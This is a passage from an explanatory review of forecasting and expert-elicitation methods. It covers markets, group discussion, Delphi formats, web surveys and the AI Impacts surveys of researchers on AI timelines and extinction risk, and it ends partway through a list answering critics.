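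Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers had adjusted the average by giving less weight to old forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and recalibrating the result. A market makes the first two adjustments more or less automatically, because the price reflects the latest trades and people who keep losing have less left to bet.

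Recalibration here usually means pushing the average away from 50%. If several people hold different pieces of evidence and each says 70%, the evidence put together probably supports more than 70%. One common recipe raises the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}.$$

With $a = 2$, the formula raises a pooled 70% to 84% and lowers a pooled 2% to 0.04%. Researchers can fit $a$ to hundreds of past outcomes on geopolitical questions, but they have no such outcomes for AI catastrophe. Applying $a = 2$ from other questions would reduce a 2% estimate of that risk by a factor of nearly fifty.

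Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* reports that, with these adjustments, team polls were the most accurate method in the study. The benefit of teams therefore survived pooling. The analysis excluded superforecasters, so they did not contribute to this result. Markets and polls can also be combined. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining people's stated probabilities with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, which means that the traders knew things their trades did not reveal.

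### Five people and one minute

The project's teams wrote to each other for months, but much shorter conversations in person can also help. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment on the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. A speaker asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five, which had 60 seconds per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. A sixth person recorded each group's answers without taking part. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

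The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Discussion cut the typical individual's error by 31%. On the four questions the groups hadn't discussed, averages of the second answers improved by less than 3%, so a second attempt on its own helped little. The organisers had incomplete data for most groups, and the complete ones may have been better organised than the rest. But the result also appeared in the laboratory, where four groups of five students beat the average of the whole auditorium.

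This seems to contradict the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which social influence reduced diversity without reducing error. The difference may be that their participants saw numbers but could not argue. Navajas and colleagues tested seven simple rules the groups might have used to combine their first answers, including the mean, the median and deferring to the most confident person. The groups' actual answers were better than those produced by any of the seven rules. The students in the laboratory said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

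One group was not enough, though. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent people, and the advantage became clear only when the researchers averaged three or more groups. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. If people share a bias $b$ and their other errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ people is

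$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more people's estimates shrinks their individual errors but not the bias they share. Suppose people guessing a height share a bias of 60 metres and their errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 200 metres. The typical error is then 108 metres for the average of five people and 60 metres for the average of 1,400. Now suppose that discussion in groups of five cuts the bias to 20 metres and leaves group answers with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The typical error is then about 102 metres for one group, hardly better than for five separate people, but 54 metres for the average of four groups, better than for the 1,400. In the real data too, discussion made estimates more alike within groups and more different between groups, which left more error for averaging across groups to cancel.

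For a panel of 20 experts, this suggests holding four separate discussions instead of one. *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* describes a test of the same idea on real geopolitical questions. Volunteers searched the web under time pressure and discussed their forecasts online in groups of about five or about 25, and crowds made up of small independent groups did better than undivided ones.

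Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic forecast*, extended the small-group method from factual questions to predictions. They asked lay people to forecast, and had small groups discuss the question and reach a consensus. Discussion made the individual predictions significantly more accurate. The average of just two consensus predictions, fewer than Navajas and colleagues needed, was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones.

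How a group uses its discussion time seems to affect its accuracy. *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which groups of four discussed estimation questions in text chatrooms. Some groups swapped guesses and settled on something in the middle. Others broke the problem into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a building of about 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. Groups that broke problems down more were more accurate, even though their members had started out no better than anyone else. When the researchers randomly told some groups to break problems down and others to combine their guesses, the first set again did better. Forecasters can also break an AI catastrophe into steps, but while most people know roughly how high a storey is, nobody has a comparable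 figure for the chance that a company notices in time that its model is deceiving it.

### When talking helps

Other experiments found that discussion was much less reliable. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams on distances, historical dates, stock prices and other quantities. Participants typed in an estimate, talked with a few others for two or three minutes, then typed in another estimate. They didn't have to agree. Silver and Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that the group's average improved only about 55% to 60% of the time, while the group became more confident about 90% of the time.

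These results fit with those from the auditorium better than they seem to. Silver and colleagues looked at one group at a time, and a single group was also unreliable in Buenos Aires. The chatroom results are harder to reconcile, because even a single group's consensus answers were clearly better than the average of its members' first guesses.

Silver and colleagues could predict which spoken discussions would help by asking people beforehand how confident they were. Discussion was more likely to improve the average when the more accurate members were also the more confident ones, whatever the group's overall level of confidence. Groups tend to listen to whoever sounds sure, so it matters whether that person knows the answer. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a similar pattern online, where the average moved towards the truth because accurate people held on to their estimates.

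An organiser may be able to improve that distribution. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports an experiment in which people first discussed unrelated problems in groups. Their ratings of their own competence then matched their accuracy more closely, so it became worthwhile to weight their estimates by those ratings. Without the discussions, weighted averages were less accurate than unweighted ones.

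### Evidence that never comes up

Mellers and colleagues had reasons to expect that teams might fail, including a line of research that began with a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus. In that experiment, small groups of students chose between imaginary candidates for student president. Most groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the information, but most picked someone else when the experimenters scattered the information about the best candidate's strengths among the members.

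Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile. Suppose candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. All three members of a committee know B's four, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each privately prefers B, by four to two. If they shared everything they knew, A would win, by six to four. In practice they mostly talk about B, because any of the three can bring up B's strengths and the others will agree, while only one person can bring up each of A's. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

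*Beyond group level* reports two experiments on people's tendency to judge new information in the light of what they already prefer. Because of this tendency, almost half of all groups would choose wrongly even if they exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly. This may be a problem for procedures such as the IDEA protocol, because asking for a private estimate first protects people's independence but may also give them a preference to defend.

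Replacing discussion with an average would not help an organiser facing a hidden profile, because all three committee members prefer B on their own and the average would also favour B. Hidden profiles show that groups often miss the chance to do better than their members, which is a different problem from herding.

Laboratory experiments differ from the tournament in ways that probably favour the tournament's teams. A laboratory group has minutes to make one choice and can use only the facts the experimenters hand out. The forecasting teams had months, could search for anything, and could post a link without interrupting anyone.

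### From months to decades

In the tournament's first two years, no question stayed open for more than 418 days. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, questions across the IARPA programme typically resolved within 12 months. A forecast about AI in 2050 is well outside that range. Identifying superforecasters, weighting people by their records and showing them their scores all helped make the project work, and all of them require questions to resolve. Superforecasters have since made forecasts about AI, and the section on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament examines their record.

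The advantage from sharing news should shrink most on questions that resolve decades from now, because news from near the deadline does not exist yet. Even on questions lasting a few months, this advantage was largest near the deadline, and Ferreiro and colleagues found that forecasting error began to fall only about two months before it, although this varied between teams and questions. Reductions in noise and bias are more likely to carry over, because they come from things like checking a teammate's arithmetic or pointing to a base rate. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, which summarises the analysis by Satopää and colleagues, teams reduced noise at every time horizon and reduced bias on the longer ones, though even those lasted only months.

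The comparison with markets is somewhat encouraging for polls, which had their biggest advantage at the beginning of questions that stayed open for a long time. A market on 2050 would also tie up traders' money for decades, and few people would accept that to correct a price that was off by two percentage points.

An AI panel also has different kinds of members from the tournament's teams. Specialists in machine learning, security and public policy know different things, so they have more to gain from discussion than generalists who read the same newspapers, but they are also more exposed to hidden profiles. Discussion would help most if the most confident specialists were the most accurate. Experimenters could check this for the quantities that Silver and colleagues used, but organisers can't tell whether a panel's most persuasive member is also the best informed about the probability of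 an AI catastrophe.

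## Time limits and remote participation: comparisons from other fields

AI specialists are busy and live far apart, so an organiser may want to replace a long interview or meeting with a half-hour web form. That changes both the medium and the time people spend. Most of the controlled evidence on either change comes from other subjects, such as energy costs and bank statistics, and much more of it concerns the medium than the time.

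### A randomised test of interviews and web forms

In *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation* (2019), Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues randomly assigned students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to an interview or a web survey. Both groups gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the same 20 quantities, which would become known within months, such as how long someone would wait for a lift in the main library on a given day.

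The interviewer, a trained graduate student, asked each student for the extremes first, asked what might push the true value outside them, and then restated each answer in different words for the student to confirm. The web form also asked for the extremes first and drew the range on screen so students could adjust it.

Only seven of the 20 questions allowed a fair comparison. The first two rows of the table cover those seven, and the last two cover the whole exercise.

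| Measure | Web form | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| True value fell outside the student's 90% range | 51% | 55% |
| Width of the range, relative to the median | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Median time taken | 36 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Students who answered everything | 34 of 47 | 37 of 45 |

The differences in the first two rows and in overall accuracy were not significant. The interviews were significantly more accurate on two questions and the web form on one. The statistical tests treated about 500 answers from 73 people as independent, so they could have missed a small difference.

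Both groups were badly overconfident. Their 90% ranges should have missed the true value 10% of the time, but missed it about half the time. If the students' errors followed a normal distribution centred on the truth, their ranges would have needed to be about two and a half times as wide.

The gap in completion could easily be chance. The interview figure also starts from people who had already booked an appointment, which flatters it.

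The 13 discarded questions matter at least as much as the seven that remained. On eight of them, the true value lay outside the web form's initial range. Students using the form could extend the scale, but the initial range anchored them, and their answers were significantly less accurate than those of the interviewed students. Four of those eight questions also asked for an answer in minutes when the true value was under four minutes. Of the other five discarded questions, two were affected by software malfunctions, one was worded differently in the two versions, and two had outcomes that the researchers could not establish.

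The experiment shows that a web form can match an interview when the form works, but this form failed on half of its questions. Baker and colleagues could identify the failures because they knew the true values. Their main worry was that organisers of a real elicitation would have accepted the bad answers as legitimate. A survey that asks for the arrival year of AGI on a slider from 2030 to 2100 could have the same fault, and the results would not reveal it.

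They suggest first asking each person for a low and a high value and building the scale from those. They also suggest letting people choose their own units and checking answers as they arrive so that organisers can go back to anyone who misread a question.

### Energy experts

Students answering questions about their own campus may behave differently from experts forecasting decades ahead. The evidence on experts comes mainly from energy research, where the comparisons did not randomise the medium.

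In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies. They measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, divided by the median. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by mail, after adjustment for the technology, the expert's sector and region, and the assumed research budget. The remote studies also addressed overconfidence. One had experts work through training modules and then imagine scenarios in which the true cost fell outside their range.

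Interviewed experts' ranges were wider because they gave lower best-case costs, not higher worst-case ones. Nemet and colleagues therefore think that interviewers prompt experts to consider technical possibilities more than obstacles. Interviews about AI timelines might similarly bring forward the earliest date an expert considers plausible without changing the latest, but nobody has shown that they do.

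Widening every range by a third would help overconfident people, but their ranges would still be much too narrow. Under the same normal-distribution assumption, it would reduce the interviewed students' misses from 55% to about 43%.

Nemet and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, that experts willing to give up hours for an interview may take a broader view of uncertainty to begin with. The 16 studies generally used one medium each, so wording and background material changed along with the medium, and the effective sample for comparing media is closer to 16 studies than to 169 people. No one could score forecasts of 2030 costs at the time, so it was not known whether the wider ranges were more accurate.

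An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013), suggested the opposite. It combined three studies with 67 experts, of whom only 12 answered in person, supplying 3% of the observations. The in-person experts gave ranges about 40% narrower than the online experts did, but the effect changed sign when the model allowed for fixed differences between individuals. Answering in person rather than online had no significant effect on median cost estimates in the main analysis. With so few interviews, the paper is weak evidence in either direction.

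After answering online, 17 of the experts attended a workshop where they discussed the reasons for their estimates and could revise them. Only a few did, and their changes were marginal.

Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2014), in *Facing the experts*, came closer to a direct comparison by asking both groups the same questions. The questions were about the energy penalty of carbon capture, which is the energy a power plant uses to capture and compress its carbon dioxide. They interviewed 15 experts, two of them by phone, and received web responses from 12. The interviewed experts were more pessimistic. Their predicted median penalty was 0.04 higher, against a baseline of about 0.20, a gap at least as large as the effect of any policy scenario in the study.

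However, almost all the interviewed experts worked in the United States, and almost all the web respondents worked in Europe. When the researchers added nationality to the model, the effect of the medium became less significant. The samples overlap too little to separate the effects of medium and nationality.

For the three most mature technologies, range widths did not differ between interviews and the web form, unlike in the pooled data from the 16 studies. Interviewed experts expressed more doubt than web respondents about whether the less mature technologies would work at all, but much of that difference probably came from the questions. Early interviewees said that some technologies might never be viable, so the interviewers began asking for a probability of viability. The web form had no such question, and when the researchers followed up with the web respondents, only one gave a probability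 that any technology would fail.

The researchers invited 236 experts to take the web survey. Of these, 41 replied and 12 (5%) finished. With so few respondents, the opinions of those who happened to have time could easily outweigh any effect of the survey form.

Some of those who finished may have been satisficing, the survey researchers' term for taking shortcuts to get through a questionnaire. Most web respondents assessed most of the technologies, while six of the 15 interviewed experts assessed only two. One web respondent later explained that his numbers expressed a general opinion about the policies and were not his actual estimates. Without a follow-up call, the organisers would have averaged his numbers with the others.

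### Terminals against a meeting

For *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, Brockhoff recruited 32 employees of banks in Kiel in 1973 and randomly assigned them to groups of five, seven, nine and eleven. Each group ran a five-round Delphi on computer displays and met in person at a later session. In both settings they answered factual questions about finance and predicted figures such as share prices, mostly no more than six months ahead.

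The employees were randomly assigned to groups, but everyone used the terminals first, so practice or boredom could have affected the meetings. Anonymity, the number of rounds and the need for a unanimous answer also differed between the terminals and the meetings, so the study cannot isolate the effect of computer communication.

It does offer a small test of rounds on real forecasts. The typical relative error of individual forecasts changed as follows between the first and fifth rounds:

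| Group size | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Three groups improved and one got worse, but the differences between rounds were not significant. Answers converged for 80% to 100% of the forecasting questions across the groups, including 80% in the one that got worse. Brockhoff concluded that it was not worth going beyond the third round.

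Attendance was slightly better at the terminals than at the meetings, which three people missed. Participants also more often gave their own expertise a high rating at the terminals than in the meetings, where colleagues sometimes asked for the rating directly. These high ratings did not help identify the best forecasters, because the people who rated themselves highest were not reliably the most accurate.

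Five of Brockhoff's questions were unclearly worded. Groups sitting together could settle the meaning immediately. In two cases at the terminals, he scored participants against the correct answer to the question as they had understood it.

A similar problem arose in the student experiment and the carbon capture survey. The best-supported difference between the media is that misunderstandings are more likely to remain in the data when people answer alone on a screen. The evidence that interviews widen experts' ranges is weaker, because it comes from a comparison without randomisation and the only randomised experiment found no such effect. That experiment also found no loss of accuracy online, but it tested only students on near-term questions, using a form that worked.

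### Email and video

Email suits experts who cannot be online at the same time. In conservation biology, 16 experts judged the extinction risk of nine Australian birds mostly by email. They gave private estimates, saw one another's numbers, discussed the differences and revised. The process took nearly six months. Estimates converged somewhat in the second round, but about 2% still did not overlap. There was no in-person panel for comparison, so the study shows that the procedure is workable but gives little evidence of how email affected the answers.

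Video lets experts talk live without travelling. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework depends on live conversation because experts discuss their individual judgments and agree on one probability distribution. *Using expert knowledge to support Endangered Species Act decision‐making for data‐deficient species* describes a remote version for three underground aquatic species, with the evidence presented by video conference. It shows that the remote format is feasible but provides no scored comparison with meeting in person.

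Tests of the IDEA protocol, which also works remotely, come up with the panels on AI-enabled cyber risk.

### Three kinds of time limit

"Too little time" can mean a deadline for each answer, a short session, or too many questions for the session. Any one of these can occur without the others.

The groups in the Buenos Aires auditorium had one minute to discuss each question, and their estimates improved after the discussion. Because every group had the same time limit, the experiment cannot show whether five minutes would have been better. A very short deadline could also make hidden profiles worse in a mixed panel of specialists, though this is only an inference from the laboratory experiments.

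The evidence on short sessions is indirect. Baker and colleagues' web respondents spent a median of 36 minutes on 20 questions, or just under two minutes each, while interviews took about four and a half minutes per question. The web respondents were no less accurate on the comparable questions. This does not rule out an effect of time, because the interviews spent some of their extra minutes on conversation, the web group chose its own pace, and students can probably estimate the queue for a library computer as well in two minutes as in five. Interviews about carbon capture took between two and eight hours, and one of the experts said the process gave him time to work through his assessments.

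Asking too many questions causes a more visible problem. Brockhoff planned 20 questions for each group, but his eleven-person Delphi group finished only 16. The Delphi sessions took 200 to 240 minutes, against 140 to 200 for the meetings. People typed more slowly than they talked, and the computer handled their messages one at a time. Towards the end, some participants used the space for arguments to express impatience.

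The bird panel had a heavier workload, with up to 125 parameters per bird. An initial assessment took one hour on average and up to 13 hours. If a bird with all 125 parameters were assessed in one hour, each parameter would get under 30 seconds.

Baker and colleagues tested for fatigue by putting two questions near the start for some students and near the end for others. Position made no significant difference to accuracy, either online or in person. But answering twenty questions about campus life and popular culture is not very tiring, so the result is weak evidence that fatigue would not affect accuracy on a questionnaire that takes a whole day.

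Repeated rounds multiply the time each panel member must spend. At the interview pace of four and a half minutes per answer, a member who answers 20 questions in each of three rounds needs four and a half hours, not counting reading or discussion. The carbon capture interviewees dealt with a similar constraint by skipping technologies they knew less about, which gives the organiser fewer estimates but probably better ones.

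None of these studies randomly assigned forecasters different amounts of time and then scored their forecasts, so the effect of time on accuracy is largely untested here.

### Delphi without rounds

Much of the time in a conventional Delphi study is spent waiting for the slowest participant in each round. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. IZT's *Real-Time Delphi* describes a web platform where participants can read everyone else's assessments from the beginning and revise their own as often as they like.

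Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared real-time Delphi studies with conventional ones and found no significant differences in the final results. They also report that the real-time format reduces dropout and fits better around experts' schedules. The similar results are reassuring for someone who already trusts conventional Delphi studies, but they do not show that either format is accurate. The lack of a significant difference also does not establish that the two formats produce the same results.

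*Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised comparison of the two formats, run within a project to choose which outcomes to measure in trials of treatments for newborn babies with a brain condition. Participants rated the importance of 86 outcomes on a nine-point scale. According to *COHESION*, which reports on the wider project, the three-round version took 20 weeks and the real-time version 14, including recruitment. The trial tests whether the format changes people's priorities, but it can't show which format is more accurate because priorities have no true value to score against.

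For forecasts, the main danger is that early arrivals influence everyone else. Suppose five panellists privately expect an event in 2030, 2034, 2036, 2050 and 2060, a mean of 2042. Each logs in once and gives an answer halfway between their private forecast and the average of the answers already on the screen. If they log in from earliest private forecast to latest, the panel's mean is about 2037. If they log in in the opposite order, it is about 2049, even though their private forecasts are the same.

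The gap would close if everyone kept returning and weighed their private view against the group's each time, but it would remain if most people logged in only once, as busy experts may well do. The organiser also loses the independent first answers. Asking for each person's estimate before showing them any others would preserve those answers and still avoid the wait between rounds.

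## Question wording and answer scales: the AI Impacts surveys and the odds experiment

If survey respondents can't see each other's answers, early answers can't influence later ones, but the question wording and answer scale still can. The largest test of how these choices affect AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, and the answers to some versions differed by decades.

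### How the surveys work

Each survey is an online questionnaire with no feedback and no second round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied (21%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the next two surveys. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 took part (17%). In 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at any of five conferences or in a journal, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%).

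The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to give people with strong views about risk less reason to reply. The organisers offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, found that the paid group replied much more often, and then paid everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

To keep it that short, the organisers gave each person a random subset of the questions. Everyone estimated dates for four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The organisers also split the respondents at random into two equal groups, and each group answered all its date questions in one form:

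- Fixed-years: how likely is this within 10, 20 and 50 years?
- Fixed-probabilities: in how many years will this be 10%, 50% and 90% likely?

Either way, a respondent supplies three points that link a year to a probability. The organisers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using the gamma distribution:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(s)}\int_0^{t/b} u^{s-1}e^{-u}\,du.$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the milestone arrives within $t$ years, $s$ sets the shape of the curve and $b$ stretches it along the time axis. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. A computer picks the $s$ and $b$ that bring the curve closest to the three points. The organisers then averaged the respondents' curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

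That date can differ a lot from the typical respondent's answer. Suppose three people's curves have the simplest gamma shape ($s = 1$) and reach 50% after 10, 20 and 200 years. The average curve reaches 50% after about 25 years, while the median of the three dates is 20 years and their mean is 77.

Other analysts process the same kind of answers differently. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed a similar population in 2019 and took the median $s$ and the median $b$ across respondents. This gave a steeper group curve, though the 50% year hardly changed. They also note that a gamma curve always ends at 100%, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the milestone may never arrive. In the 2023 survey,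 the organisers recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

A fair number of respondents had trouble with the questions. The organisers discarded 555 answers from 206 people, about 7% of those who gave dates, because the answers gave a milestone a lower probability of arriving by a later year than by an earlier one, which is logically inconsistent.

### Years or probabilities

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which the organisers defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's curve reached 50% after 17 years, while the fixed-years group's curve took 34 years. Both groups answered about the same event and respondents were assigned to them at random, so the wording caused the gap.

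Averaging the two groups' curves gave 24 years, or 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date. This change drew a lot of attention, but it was smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings in 2023. The shift was still real, because both groups in 2023 gave earlier dates than the combined 2022 date.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same effect. In their regression, fixed-probabilities wording shortened timelines by 57%, and no respondent characteristic or other survey feature in the full model made a significant difference. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the apparent exception. In May 2024 the researchers asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, and the medians of the fitted curves did not differ significantly between the two wordings.

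Their raw answers agree less well. The median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 70% chance by 2100, while the median researcher in the fixed-probabilities group gave 2100 as the year the chance would reach 90%. Among the public, the fixed-years median was 60% by 2100, but the fixed-probabilities group reached 90% in 2075. So the usual gap, with earlier dates from the fixed-probabilities group, appeared late in the curve but not in the middle.

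Dreksler and colleagues suggest one reason. Their fixed-probabilities question did not let people answer "never", so someone who doubted that AI would ever have experiences still had to name a year for a 90% chance. The fixed-years version let that person enter 5% for every date. The AI Impacts respondents could type "never", but asking when something becomes 90% likely still implies that it will.

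The curve-fitting probably adds to the gap. Suppose someone gives 10%, 19% and 35% for 10, 20 and 40 years. These answers don't include the year when the chance reaches 50%, so it has to be read off the fitted curve, which puts it about 64 years away with $s = 1$. A person with the same beliefs in the fixed-probabilities group names the 50% year directly, and may well pick something nearer and rounder. This is an inference from how the method works, since the surveys did not test it.

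### Every task or every occupation

The organisers asked another random group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As they did for the question about every task, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table gives the years when the combined curves reached 10% and 50%.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
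|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023 the 50% date for full automation of occupations was 69 years after the 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than that point, but respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years after.

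The words "task" and "occupation" may not have caused all of this. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint) adds that respondents may have thought of physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Because respondents were randomly assigned, the difference in their answers can be attributed to the whole set of questions, but not to any particular part of it.

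Another method gave a result close to the "every task" date. The organisers asked respondents how much of the gap to human-level performance in their own area of AI had closed since they began working in it. Extending that pace in a straight line gave a median of 19 years. Most respondents also said progress had sped up, so a straight line probably gives too late a date. But nobody knows what share of areas must reach human level before machines can do everything, so the figure is at best a rough check.

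The trends also differed between the two wordings, even though the organisers kept the questions nearly identical from survey to survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. Fewer than 100 people answered about occupations in 2016 and about 200 in 2022, so some of that movement is probably noise. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

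AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. It has also published a newer report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Comparing it with earlier results requires matching the question wording as well as the year, because the 2023 survey alone could support a headline date of 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

A looser definition does not reliably bring the date forward, either. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That threshold is much lower than every task, but the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers processed the same way. The surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons. It still suggests that respondents answer from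 a general sense of when "human-level AI" will come and pay limited attention to the exact threshold.

### Which wording is closer to the truth

In 2017, Grace and colleagues wrote that earlier forecasting research gave no clear guidance on which of the two forms is more accurate, so they averaged them. Grace and colleagues did the same in the 2024 preprint. Averaging is reasonable when nothing favours either form, but the result depends on weighting them equally.

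The best evidence on the two answer formats comes from ordinary forecasting questions. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online to forecast continuous quantities, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a given day. In the quantile format, which resembles fixed-probabilities questions, people gave the values they thought the quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges chosen by the researchers. Each participant answered two of the question sets at the start and again near the end, with the formats swapped.

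The quantile format was much better at identifying who was good at forecasting:

| Measure | Quantile format | Probability format |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of the variation in people's accuracy in those two surveys that their scores in the three surveys between them explained | 66% | 17% |
| Internal consistency of the question sets (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |

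These figures measure reliability, or how consistently a test ranks people, and do not show that quantile forecasts are more accurate. Each format also needed its own scoring rule, and simulations by Zhu and colleagues show that the probability format's rule brings the scores of good and bad forecasters closer together when outcomes are unsurprising. Part of the quantile format's advantage may therefore come from the scoring rule. Some participants also misunderstood the quantile format and entered values that did not rise from the 5% to the 95% quantile, much like the AI researchers whose probabilities fell over time.

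The result supports using the quantile format when an organiser wants to give more weight to good forecasters. It is weaker evidence about which AI date to believe, because a respondent can be consistently wrong.

The 39 milestones could eventually show which dates are more accurate, since some are forecast to be reached within a few years. But milestones reached early can be scored first, so a tally taken now would favour the earlier dates even if they were no better overall. A fair comparison would use only milestones whose forecast windows have closed, whether or not AI had reached them.

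### Four questions about extinction

In 2023 the organisers also varied the questions about disaster. Every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", then answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

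| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

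Extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one way the second could happen. Yet respondents who read about loss of control gave higher estimates on average, by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause seems to make an outcome easier to imagine, and psychologists have long known that probability judgments depend on how a question describes the event.

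The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect of wording. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps to the next round number once slightly more than half of the group gives at least that number. Here the share giving at least 10% went from 47% to 51%. In another case, the median alone could hide an effect of wording completely.

The answers to all four questions are lopsided, with means two or three times the medians. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question was nearly the same, so the difference may come from sampling or timing.

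### Do the questions presuppose the risk?

Press coverage of the 2023 survey focused on the median of 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that asking about extinction in this way already promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He had declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected in particular to questions that told people to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, and said almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

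In the same article, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam said he regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out AI ethics conferences, and thought senior researchers with full inboxes would be less likely to reply.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) answers mainly the worries about sampling:

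- Few people left when they reached the questions on risk. Of those who answered anything, 95% got to the end. Even if the missing 5% had all been the least worried, the true median would sit at what is now the 47.5th percentile, which is also 5%.
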